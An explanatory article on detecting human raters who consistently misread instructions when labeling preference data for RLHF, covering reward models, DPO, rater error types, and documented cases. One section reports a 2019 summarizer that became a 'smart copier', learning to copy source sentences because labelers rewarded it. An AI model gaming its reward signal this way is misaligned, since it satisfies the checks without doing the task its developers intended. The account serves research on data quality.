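# Detecting human raters who consistently misread instructions in feedback data

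## How human ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does, and the system learns by trial and error to score well. Nobody knows how to write such a formula for "a helpful answer". In RLHF, the system therefore learns its objective from human feedback (Kaufmann, Weng et al., *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023).

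Language models first learn to predict text from large collections of writing, and developers then use RLHF to steer what the models produce. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls it the dominant method of its kind and divides it into four steps. First, people rank several outputs by some criterion. If more than one person judged the same output, the developer combines their judgments. The developer then uses the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which can score any output. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher.

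Researchers also call raters annotators, labelers or crowdworkers. Some raters misunderstand the developer's instructions and carefully apply their own version of the task to item after item. Their errors push labels in the same direction, so collecting more data from them only repeats the mistake, whereas careless errors go in both directions and largely cancel out in a large dataset. Finding these raters later depends heavily on what the developer recorded when the ratings came in.

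Developers still pay for these judgments. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers. Other developers reuse older work. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, relies on an existing open reward model and no new human labels. A developer who reuses a reward model also inherits any mistakes in the labels it was trained on.

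### One comparison, from the instructions to the database

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes OpenAI's early project on summarizing Reddit posts. Raters received written instructions that named six qualities of a good summary: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Qualities near the top of the list counted for more, but the instructions gave no fixed rule for trading one against another. Raters would learn how to make those trade-offs through practice and feedback.

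One of the posts in the paper comes from a 20-year-old man who wants tips for his first date, a bicycle trip to the beach. Summary A mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago, and asks what to bring and do. Summary B keeps the details that this is his first date and that he is nervous. A rater given this pair would read both summaries without the post and write down what each seems to mean, then read the post and mark a 9-point scale from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other. A rater who puts capturing the post's essence first would probably favor B. One who took "concise" to be the main point of the instructions would favor A, which is slightly shorter, and would feel sure of having followed them.

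Before training, the graded mark usually shrinks to a bare winner and loser. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, describes this as near-universal practice. The stored row then looks like this:

| Prompt | Chosen reply | Rejected reply | Rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit post about the date | Summary B | Summary A | ID number, if the developer keeps it |

Converting ratings into a training signal discards the rater's confidence and the position of each summary on the screen, unless the developer stores them separately. The data never included the rater's understanding of the task.

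*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a team of about 40 contractors who scored each reply from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) and then ranked the replies, with rank 1 for the best. The number 1 therefore has opposite meanings on consecutive pages. Both ends of each scale are labeled, which should prevent most mix-ups. But the contractors ranked four to nine replies at a time, and a ranking of nine replies without ties yields 36 pairs, so one reversed ranking of that size would add 36 reversed pairs to the dataset.

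OpenAI also changed the contractors' instructions during the project. Contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled training data, but OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations. A contractor who missed the change would have kept diligently applying the old rule. Outsiders would struggle to notice such a mistake because labs normally keep their instructions private, as Lambert points out, and people who download a preference dataset often can't tell how raters should have read the task.

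### From choices to scores

Reward models usually learn from these rows through the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns every reply a score, r, and sets the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1 and the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result, because the prediction depends only on the difference.

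The reward model itself is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. For a prompt x, a chosen reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l, training minimizes the average over all rows of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

With the scores above, a row in which the rater chose A has a loss of 0.31, and a row in which the rater chose B has a loss of 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss, and each row pulls on the scores more strongly the worse they predicted its label. The pull is 0.27 for the row that favors A and 0.73 for the row that favors B, so a label that contradicts the current scores moves them almost three times as much as one that agrees. This helps correct the scores when they are wrong, but it does harm when the rater is mistaken.

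Neither formula contains a term for the rater. Bradley-Terry does allow for disagreement, since it expects 27% of choices to go to B, but it treats that disagreement as chance and assumes the same odds for everybody. A row from a careful rater and a row from someone who read the scale backwards enter the loss in the same way. (Some later models add a reliability number for each rater.)

Reinforcement learning then uses the scores as its reward. The language model writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty subtracted from the score discourages the language model from drifting too far from its starting version. Raters need not see any of these replies, so the reward model applies what it learned from the raters, including any mistakes, to prompts they never judged.

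Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) solve the known formula for the best language model under a given reward and drift penalty for the reward. The score of a reply becomes β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], where π is the probability that the model in training gives the reply, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, and β is the strength of the penalty. A leftover term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reply's score is subtracted from the other's. Putting this score into the loss above trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected replies.

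DPO needs the same rows but trains the model on them directly, so misread labels affect the model without first passing through a separate reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues say an advantage of the two-stage method is that developers can evaluate the reward model on its own. With DPO, developers lose that natural place to look for problems.

### What the stored data can reveal later

If a developer suspects, months after the ratings came in, that a rater misread the task, the obvious check is to compare that rater's answers with other raters' answers to the same items. This requires having more than one rater judge some items, which costs money. Stiennon and colleagues gave most comparisons to a single rater and drew only 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool. They knew that raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, and that taking the most common answer of three raters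 raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one label per comparison so they could get through more comparisons.

Many preference datasets hold one judgment per pair for the same reason. *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of reward modeling, took a dataset with four judgments per pair and kept one at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

Having several people rate the same pair is of little use for finding individual raters who misread instructions unless the developer also keeps rater identities. HelpSteer2, a public dataset from NVIDIA, had three to five annotators on each pair, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024). But Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that it ships with combined scores and no annotator identities, so an outsider cannot tell whether one person gave the odd answers. PRISM, another public dataset, links ratings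 to participants but has only one participant per conversation. MultiPref has both rater identities and multiple ratings, with two crowdworkers and two experts on every pair. Jha could therefore compare the two experts' labels on each item, and found that they differed 50.1% of the time.

| Dataset | Judgments per item | Rater identity | Possible check on a rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Four | Kept | Against three other people on the same pair |
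| HelpSteer2 | Three to five | Missing from the public version | None for individuals |
| PRISM | One | Kept | Against the rater's own answers to similar items |
| OpenAI's Reddit summaries | Mostly one | Kept by the developer | Against others, on the shared 10–20% of questions |

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that each PRISM participant gave to very similar items, and counted a conflict when two scores differed by 15 points or more. The median participant was in conflict on more than half of these pairs. This check is a good way to find people who answer at random or change their minds, but it would miss a rater who consistently applies the wrong rule, because both scores would be wrong in the same way.

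*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous votes can't distinguish between some causes of disagreement. If votes on one pair split evenly between A and B, every rater may be choosing at random. Half the raters may always choose A and the other half always B. Or nobody may have a preference, and the screen forced them to choose. All three situations produce the same anonymous data, so no statistical test on those data can tell them apart, however many votes there are.

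Asking the same people again separates the second situation from the other two. The proof shows that

(chance that two different raters disagree) − (chance that one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer) = τ/2,

where τ measures lasting differences between raters. For the coin-tossers both chances are one half, so τ is 0. For the two fixed camps the chances are one half and zero, so τ is 1. Detecting the raters with no preference takes a different remedy, a button that lets them decline to choose.

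The result has two practical limits. It assumes that repeated answers are independent apart from the rater's stable outlook, which is false if the rater remembers the first answer. It also treats each item separately, so the paper's guarantee requires about 3,800 repeated pairs for a single item, with a margin of 0.2 on τ and 95% confidence. A misreading is easier to catch than this suggests, because it affects a rater's answers across many items, which the developer can pool. Repetition cannot distinguish a rater who misread the task from one who understood it and honestly holds an unusual view, because both answer consistently.

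The order of the replies also matters. If the newer model's reply is always on the left, a rater who habitually clicks left will seem to prefer the newer model. Randomizing the order keeps this habit from favoring either model, but the developer must store where each reply appeared, because a row with only "chosen" and "rejected" doesn't record it. Jha reports that labels in MultiPref favor reply B by 1.78 to 1. That ratio alone doesn't show whether raters favored the position or the better replies happened to be there. When Jha had three language models judge the same kind of pairs, swapping the order reversed their verdict on 24% to 45% of items. Human raters may be more consistent, but checking this requires a dataset that records the order.

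Finally, a developer needs enough items from each rater. MultiPref has about 42,000 judgments from 227 people, an average of roughly 184 each. Careless sampling can leave some raters with a single comparison, so *ResponseRank* added raters' comparisons in whole groups when it needed a smaller set. With few items, a rater who reads the scale backwards is easy to confuse with one who guesses. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that their raters agreed with the researchers on 73% of training comparisons. An equally skilled rater who read the scale backwards would agree on 27%, and one guessing at random on 50%. With ten checkable items, the guesser would get three or fewer right 17% of the time. With 100 items, the guesser would get 27 or fewer right less than once in 100,000 tries. But when only 10–20% of a rater's questions come from a shared pool, the rater must complete 500 to 1,000 comparisons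 before 100 of them can be checked against anyone else's.

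## Misreading compared with guessing, adversarial rating and honest disagreement

When one rater keeps disagreeing with the others, the right response depends on the cause. Telling a careless rater to concentrate may help, but it won't help one who misunderstood the task. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers about labeling projects. It cites research on managers who treated all low agreement as rater error and refused to pay large groups of people, although such widespread disagreement more likely comes from unclear instructions or unanswerable items.

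To judge a pair of replies properly, a rater has to compare them, apply the standard in the instructions and record the result correctly. A misreader compares them but applies a different standard or uses the form incorrectly. A guesser skips the comparison, so the answer doesn't depend on which reply is better. An adversarial rater works out the right answer and deliberately gives another. Honest disagreement occurs when raters all understand and follow the instructions but differ on something the instructions leave open.

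Guessers often don't answer at random. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets that still contained known spammers: 19 of 123 people who rated the safety of AI output, and 40 of 207 who answered a survey of crowdworkers. Most of the spammers' answers looked statistically like those of genuine raters. The few spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer nearly every time. In preference data, a rater who always clicks the left reply is also a guesser, provided the replies are in random order.

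| Rater | How the answer arises | Share of right answers | Same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | The requested standard, with some slips | Well above half | Usually |
| Inverted | A sound judgment, reported backwards | Well below half | Usually |
| Wrong-criterion | A different standard | Depends on how often the two standards agree | Usually |
| Guesser | No real comparison | About half | Half the time if random, always if fixed |
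| Adversarial | A sound judgment, then a false report | Below half, perhaps only on chosen items | Usually, if the rater sticks to the plan |
| Honest dissenter | The requested standard, with a personal view on open points | No settled right answer on those points | Usually |

### Four kinds of misreading

The simplest misreading reverses the direction of the answer. Suppose a developer collecting safety data asks raters to mark the more harmful of two replies. A rater used to picking the better reply marks the safer one every time. This rater can tell which reply is more harmful, but gives the opposite of the correct answer.

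Other raters use the wrong criterion. Suppose the instructions put accuracy first, and someone asks how long to boil an egg. One reply gives the correct time in a sentence, and the other gives a wrong time in four friendly paragraphs. A rater who thinks the task is to reward effort picks the longer reply. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees described a similar good-faith shortcut, in which people judged the sentiment of a text from keywords without reading it closely.

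Wrong-criterion raters are hard to spot because how often they are right depends on the dataset. Suppose a rater who should pick the more accurate reply always picks the longer one. If the longer reply is more accurate in 60% of pairs, the rater is right 60% of the time and looks like a mediocre but honest worker. If length is unrelated to accuracy, the rater scores 50%, like a guesser. If the longer reply is usually less accurate, the rater scores below 50% and looks as if they were inverting their ratings.

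A rater can also understand a rule but get its scope wrong. Many instructions tell raters to favor a refusal when the user asks for something dangerous. A rater who applies this rule to anything that sounds violent will prefer a refusal to a good programming answer when the user asks "How do I kill a Python process?" These errors affect only one kind of item, so they barely lower the rater's average. If the rater is right on 20% of such items and 80% of the rest, and such items make up 10% of the work, overall accuracy is still 74%.

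Finally, a rater may apply the right rule to the right items but set the threshold in the wrong place. Suppose the instructions tell raters to reject a reply that contains a serious factual error, and the clearer of two replies about the speed of light rounds it to 300,000 kilometers per second. A rater who counts rounding as a serious error rejects the clearer reply. This rater's mistakes cluster around borderline cases, and they all come from being too strict.

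### Five raters and a majority vote

In a hypothetical example, five people judge the same pairs of replies. A, B and C understand the task and are each right 80% of the time. D guesses. E is as skilled as A but reads the scale backwards, so E is right 20% of the time.

| Rater | Right answers | Average contribution to the vote |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 80% | +0.6 each |
| D | 50% | 0 |
| E | 20% | −0.6 |

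In the last column, a right vote counts as +1 and a wrong vote as −1. D's votes average zero, while E's cancel out those of one sound rater.

Majority voting works well when every rater is reliable. If five raters each err on 20% of items, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 5.8% of items. Replacing two of the five with guessers raises that rate to 17.6%. Replacing two with inverted raters raises it to 34.6%, almost double the rate with guessers.

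There are three ways to get a wrong majority from three sound raters and two inverted ones:

- All three sound raters are wrong, which happens on 0.8% of items. The other two votes then don't matter.
- Exactly two sound raters are wrong (9.6%) and at least one inverted rater is too (96%). Together these happen on 9.2% of items.
- Exactly one sound rater is wrong (38.4%) and so are both inverted raters (64%). Together these happen on 24.6% of items.

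Most of the harm comes from the third case. Often one sound rater slips, and the two inverted raters usually give the same wrong answer, which makes it the majority.

When all five raters vote, the majority is wrong on 24.8% of items. A, B and C alone would be wrong on only 10.4%, so paying for D and E made the labels worse. But E's answers contain as much information as A's. If the developer knew that E was inverted and reversed E's votes, the full panel's error rate would drop to 10.4%.

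Hiring more raters is a fairly practical way to offset guessing. If 40% of a panel guess and the rest are sound, about 15 raters bring the error rate back down to around 6%. If that 40% are inverted instead, it takes about 110 raters to reach the same error rate. If inverted raters outnumber sound ones, enlarging the panel makes a wrong answer more likely.

### Why misreaders pass attention and repeat checks

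A common attention check tells the rater to pick a particular answer, such as the reply on the left, to prove that they are reading. E passes this check because E is reading. A tougher check pairs a good reply with gibberish. E would fail it by reporting the gibberish as better, but a rater who judges by length would pass as long as the gibberish was short. A check catches a misreading only if the misread part of the instructions affects the answer.

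Repeated items catch random answers but miss consistent mistakes, as already noted for the PRISM check. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of always taking "helpful" to mean "informative". In the five-rater panel, suppose that each rater's slips are independent from one occasion to the next. A gives the same answer twice if both answers are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), so A repeats an answer 68% of the time. For E the two figures are reversed, and the total is also 68%. D, tossing a coin, repeats an answer 50% of the time.

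Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a formula that makes the limits of repetition clearer. They split the error in a label into three parts:

error = β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt,

where β_j reflects the difficulty of item j, ρ_i the lasting tendencies of rater i, and σ_ijt whatever affects that rater on occasion t, such as tiredness. In their illustration, two people check factual claims. One of them calls a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures false on both occasions, which counts toward ρ. The same person calls a true claim about Venus true the first time and false the second, which counts toward σ.

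Asking again reveals σ, whereas a misreading belongs to ρ, along with poor knowledge of the subject and personal bias.

The formula, if read literally as a sum, suits some misreadings better than others. A rater who is too strict pushes every score in the same direction, which a single number ρ can capture. But on a scale from −4 (the first reply is far better) to +4 (the second is far better), a rater who inverts the scale turns a true +3 into −3, an error of −6, and a true −3 into +3, an error of +6. These errors average to zero, so a developer who looked only at E's average score would see nothing unusual.

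Measures of diligence also fail to identify misreading. *Worker types and personality traits in crowdsourcing relevance labels* classifies crowdworkers as spammers or as sloppy, incompetent, competent or diligent workers, based on their speed, share of useful labels and accuracy. None of these measures records what a worker thought the task was. A slow, careful misreader would probably be classed as incompetent, although correcting a single sentence in the instructions might make that person one of the best workers.

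### Telling inverted raters from adversarial ones

E might be confused or sabotaging the data on purpose. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (Kurve, Miller and Kesidis, 2013) models a worker's skill and intention separately. In this statistical model, honest and adversarial workers both guess when an item is too hard for them. When they can solve it, honest workers give the right answer and adversarial workers pick a wrong answer at random.

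With only two replies there is only one wrong answer to pick. If s is the chance that a worker can solve the item, then

P(right, honest worker) = (1 + s)/2 and P(right, adversarial worker) = (1 − s)/2.

With s = 0.6, the honest worker is right 80% of the time and the adversarial worker 20%, the same rates as A and E. An inverted rater and an adversarial one with the same skill are equally likely to produce any given set of labels, so no analysis of the labels alone can tell them apart. In *Whose Vote Should Count More*, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues therefore give both kinds of rater the same negative score.

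A longer scale can help distinguish misreading from adversarial rating. On a 7-point scale, a rater who reads the scale backwards will turn 7 into 1 and 6 into 2, while the adversarial worker in Kurve and colleagues' model scatters answers across all the wrong options. This evidence is weak, because a real adversary could also reverse the scale exactly.

The developer can rewrite the instructions or label the ends of the scale more clearly. If E's answers flip soon afterward, E was probably confused. The developer can also ask for the same judgment in a different format. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people from a graduate computer science course score individual replies from 1 to 5 and also choose between the same replies in pairs. When the same person did both, the two formats gave opposite winners only about 12% of the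 time. A rater whose choices contradict their own scores on most pairs has very likely misread one of the forms, since a saboteur would have little reason to answer the other honestly.

Written reasons can settle some cases quickly. A rater who writes "I chose B because 1 means best" has misread the scale. An adversarial rater has to invent a reason for each false answer, and those reasons may not fit any consistent reading of the task.

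How raters respond to incentives is weaker evidence. A bonus for matching known answers gives a guesser a reason to start reading, and it may also improve the work of an adversarial rater who only wanted to be paid for less work. It won't help a misreader who believes they are doing the job correctly, at least until they fail to get the bonus and wonder why.

Where the errors fall also matters. Kurve and colleagues describe "crafty" adversaries who answer easy items correctly and give wrong answers only on harder ones, which makes them difficult to detect. More generally, someone with a goal has reason to save false answers for the items that serve it. But a rater who misunderstands the scope of an instruction also makes clustered errors, as in the Python example, so the developer has to ask whether some plausible reading of the instructions would produce the cluster.

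None of these signs is conclusive, since an adversarial rater who gets caught can claim to have misunderstood and then start rating correctly. Whether a rater is confused or adversarial matters more for deciding whom to keep than for cleaning up old labels. Consistently reversed labels need the same correction whatever the motive, but only a confused rater is worth retraining.

### Telling misreading from honest disagreement

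In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue that developers should preserve legitimate differences of opinion among raters, and they class misunderstood instructions as error. In principle, the distinction depends on whether the instructions settled the point. A rater who keeps choosing the longer of two equally accurate replies has misread or ignored the instructions if they call for the shorter one, but is expressing a preference if they don't cover length.

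Instructions are often vague. Harvey and colleagues use "error" when a rater fails to follow the instructions, and "ambiguity" when the instructions don't contain enough information to determine the answer. A rater who fills such a gap with their own rule can look exactly like one who overlooked a clear sentence. Ambiguity calls for better instructions, and error for feedback or retraining.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate errors from valid variation in labels. Four annotators judged whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed all the reasons, including their own, without names attached. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it.

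This is a sensible test for slips, but a misreader would pass it by approving the same mistaken reason twice. The annotators stood by 89% of their 1,933 explanations, while a majority of the other three accepted 83%. The gap was widest for the "neither" label. Of the 153 rejected explanations for that label, 92 were rejected by the other annotators but accepted by the person who wrote them. Misreading would produce this pattern, but so would honest disagreement. Xu and colleagues conclude that written reasons help but don't fully solve the problem.

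For preference data, the most detailed account of why raters disagree comes from *Diverging Preferences*. Raters disagreed about which reply was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers examined samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes:

| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
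|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other errors | 14% | 24% |

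One disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 160%. The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than rater errors. They find that style, complexity or an unclear prompt contributed to over 75% of disagreements.

The errors in the last row, which an early abstract of *Diverging Preferences* calls "Genuine Errors", are in the AI's replies, so the row does not show the share of disagreements caused by bad rating. Suppose one reply contains a false date, and two raters disagree about which reply is better. The rater who preferred the faulty reply may have missed the error (a slip), noticed it and thought it trivial (an honest difference), or believed that the task was only about style (a misreading). All three cases would fall in the last row.

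"Task underspecification" is just as easy to misunderstand, because it refers to the user's prompt, not the raters' instructions. In one example, the user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database). One reply describes itself as a server, and the other plays along by displaying a command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request. If the developer's instructions had a rule for such cases, a rater who broke it would be in error, but the disagreement would still be categorized as task underspecification.

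The largest category has this problem too. A disagreement about verbosity is a matter of taste only if the raters had no rule about length, or had one and understood it. A misreading could have caused a disagreement in any row of the table, so the table can't establish that fewer than 25% of disagreements should count as pure annotation error, which is what Xu and colleagues cite the work as showing.

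The categories are also hard to apply. When three of the researchers independently labeled 50 new examples from each dataset, their agreement on the exact set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and notes that these sources can interact.

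In Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment, the items on which raters strongly disagreed depended heavily on the task. The same raters judged the same replies in two formats, scoring them one at a time and choosing between them. The two sets of disputed items had an overlap score of only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets, so many items that looked ambiguous in one format caused no serious dispute in the other.

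## Documented cases of raters misreading a task

The clearest evidence that people use rating forms backwards comes from customer surveys, not AI training data. For *Did You Misclick?*, Pielot and Callegaro (2024) asked 3,000 users of a Google app how satisfied they were with it. Half saw a vertical list of answers with "very satisfied" at the top, and half saw the same list in reverse order.

| Answer | "Very satisfied" at the top | "Very dissatisfied" at the top |
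|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied | 60.9% | 51.5% |
| Somewhat satisfied | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Neither | 7.4% | 8.0% |
| Somewhat dissatisfied | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.5% | 5.0% |

Reversing the list cut the share of satisfied users (the first two rows) from 90% to 82% and raised "very dissatisfied" answers from 0.5% to 5.0%. If 7.5% of people chose by position, expecting the best answer at the top, that would account for the rise in "very dissatisfied" answers. But it would lower "very satisfied" only to 56.4%, leaving the other five points of that drop unexplained.

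A second study asked people about a popular entertainment product and had anyone who picked the answer listed first confirm that they meant it. When that answer was "very satisfied", 96 of 97 people confirmed it. When it was "very dissatisfied", only 46 of 93 did. People may be more willing to take back a harsh answer than a kind one, which makes the comparison slightly unfair. Pielot and Callegaro doubt that this explains the result, since respondents embarrassed by a harsh answer should also have taken back "somewhat dissatisfied" in large numbers.

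The third study put the list with the negative answers at the top on the Google Fonts website. Of the 4,595 visitors who confirmed or corrected their answer, 470 (10.2%) said they had picked the wrong one. Of those, 370 had picked "very dissatisfied", and most of them had meant "very satisfied". Among the 186 people who explained their mistake, 41% had expected the positive answer at the top and 30% said they had not been paying attention. A few complained that "satisfied" and "dissatisfied" look alike. Haste played a part, since 59% of the dissatisfied answers given in under 3.5 seconds were mistakes, but so were 35% of the slower ones.

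This evidence is unusually direct because the respondents said what they had meant, but each person answered only once. A rater who judges hundreds of pairs on the same form might notice the direction of the scale after a few items, or might never look at it again. Pielot and Callegaro caution that people may pay more attention in longer questionnaires, and that the effect may be weaker when the two ends of the scale don't look alike.

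### Statements that point the other way

Survey researchers have studied a related mistake for decades. Many questionnaires mix statements with opposite meanings, sometimes to catch careless respondents. A pupil who is confident in mathematics should agree with "I usually do well in mathematics" and disagree with "Mathematics is harder for me than for many of my classmates", but some pupils agree or disagree with both. In *To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items*, Steinmann reviews studies that flagged between 1% and 36% of respondents for such answers. Among fourth-graders in 2011, the rate was 2% in Sweden and 36% in Honduras.

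Researchers disagree about the cause. Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters (2018), in *Misresponse to survey questions*, distinguish inattention, where people don't process a question in detail, from difficulty, where they try but misunderstand it. They conclude that difficulty may matter more than survey researchers have traditionally thought. According to Steinmann, some people in their eye-tracking study looked longer at the negatively worded statements but still answered them inconsistently.

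Other evidence is mixed on whether inconsistent answers come from reading difficulty or carelessness. Across 38 countries, fourth-graders gave inconsistent answers more often than eighth-graders. This favors reading difficulty, since younger children read less well but probably take more care over questionnaires. In another study, poor reading comprehension was the best predictor of inconsistent answers, but low conscientiousness was second. Inconsistent respondents also do worse on school tests, but this does little to separate the two explanations because a careless pupil may be careless on the test too.

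Comments from Google's respondents suggest that expectation is a third cause. People who have filled in many forms with the best answer at the top may not check the order on the next one. The cause matters for preference data because inattention comes and goes, while a rater who finds the wording hard or expects a different layout is likely to repeat the mistake.

The survey percentages don't apply to people who rate AI output, because many come from children who had no training for the task. Some flagged answers may also be sincere, since a pupil in a strong class can do well in mathematics and still find it harder than most classmates do.

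### The summarizer that learned to copy

One of the first projects to train language models on human preferences had trouble with its raters. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the work at OpenAI, in which labelers hired through Scale AI chose the best of four texts. They picked the happiest continuation of a story for one task and the best summary of a Reddit post or news article for another.

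To check the labels on the stories and Reddit posts, two of the researchers judged a sample of items that five labelers had also judged. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The main text puts their agreement with the labelers at only 38% for story items and 46% for Reddit summaries. A table in the appendix gives those two figures as the agreement between labelers, and puts researcher-labeler agreement at 44% for stories and 38% for summaries. The two accounts conflict, but in both, the researchers agreed with the labelers much less often than with each other.

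If the table is correct, the labelers agreed with each other on summaries (46%) more often than with the researchers (38%). We would expect this if many labelers shared a standard that the researchers didn't hold, but the margins of error are 2 and 5 points, so this is weak evidence.

The trained model became what Ziegler and colleagues call a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summaries even more often, for 97% of posts and 89% of articles.

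Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the labelers followed their instructions, which said a summary was bad if it included information missing from the text but never told them to penalize copying. Copied sentences are rarely false. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained on human-written summaries.

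The second explanation is that some labelers took a shortcut. Checking whether a summary copies the text is much quicker than checking whether it is accurate and covers the important points. Labelers who mainly checked for copying were using the wrong criterion, whether they misunderstood the task or wanted to finish it quickly. Ziegler and colleagues argue that the first explanation can't account for labelers preferring copied text to human summaries. They conclude that the labelers were not judging the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn.

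Later work by several of the same researchers partly weakens this argument. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) also found that labelers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human summary. The researchers checked those choices by hand and generally agreed with them, so a preference for copied sentences isn't good evidence of misreading in news summarization.

On Reddit posts, however, the 2020 team found that simple copying did poorly with its labelers, although the 2019 labelers had overwhelmingly preferred it to human summaries. The material wasn't identical, since the 2020 team filtered its posts by topic and its human summaries by length, but the contrast still suggests that the 2019 labelers were applying a different standard to Reddit posts. Their instructions asked for a summary that was "good" and "useful" and didn't mention copying, so the case looks more like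 a gap in the instructions than a misreading.

### Better agreement in 2020

The 2020 team changed how it worked with labelers by giving them detailed instructions, answering their questions in a shared chat room and regularly telling them how they were doing. It also collected labels in large batches. In 2019 labels had gone into training almost continuously, so some of a poor worker's labels could be used before anyone noticed the problem.

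Labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on a subset of comparisons. (The estimate for training comparisons, mentioned earlier, was 73%.) It would be wrong to say that agreement had doubled from 38%, because the 2020 labelers chose between two summaries rather than four. Two people choosing at random agree half the time with two options but only a quarter of the time with four. A rough correction is

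agreement above chance = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for random choices and 100% for perfect agreement.

| Who judged the summaries | Observed | By chance | Above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: two researchers | 61% | 25% | 48% |
| 2019: a researcher and a labeler (appendix table) | 38% | 25% | 17% |
| 2020: two researchers | 73% | 50% | 46% |
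| 2020: a researcher and a labeler | 77% | 50% | 54% |

After the correction, the researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both years, while the labelers' agreement rate rose from far below the researchers' to slightly above it. Even the corrected figures aren't strictly comparable, because the items checked in 2019 were four samples from a single model, while the 2020 pairs mixed summaries from several models and from people, which may have been easier to tell apart.

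Clearer instructions and feedback could have produced the improvement by correcting a misunderstanding. But closer supervision would also make careless workers try harder, and the 2020 team recruited from two additional companies. Because these changes happened together, the figures can't show how much of the problem had been misreading.

### Opposite instructions on similar screens

Workers on Anthropic's early feedback project could easily get a task backwards. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe two jobs in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one, workers asked an AI assistant for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. The two screens looked very similar. Because harmful material can be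 upsetting, Anthropic also frequently invited red-teamers to switch to the helpful job, so the same person might have to pick the better reply in one conversation and the worse reply in the next.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes the same rule, under which red-teamers had to pick the less safe reply. Anthropic trained a preference model to give lower scores to the replies that red-teamers picked. A red-teamer who forgot the rule and picked the safer reply would have taught the model to give that reply a lower score.

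The instructions for the helpful job were fairly hard to misread. The GitHub user jareddk posted an instruction screen that closely matches the paper's description. It is titled "Train an AI assistant to be helpful and honest", with "helpful" and "honest" in bold in the explanation of which reply to choose.

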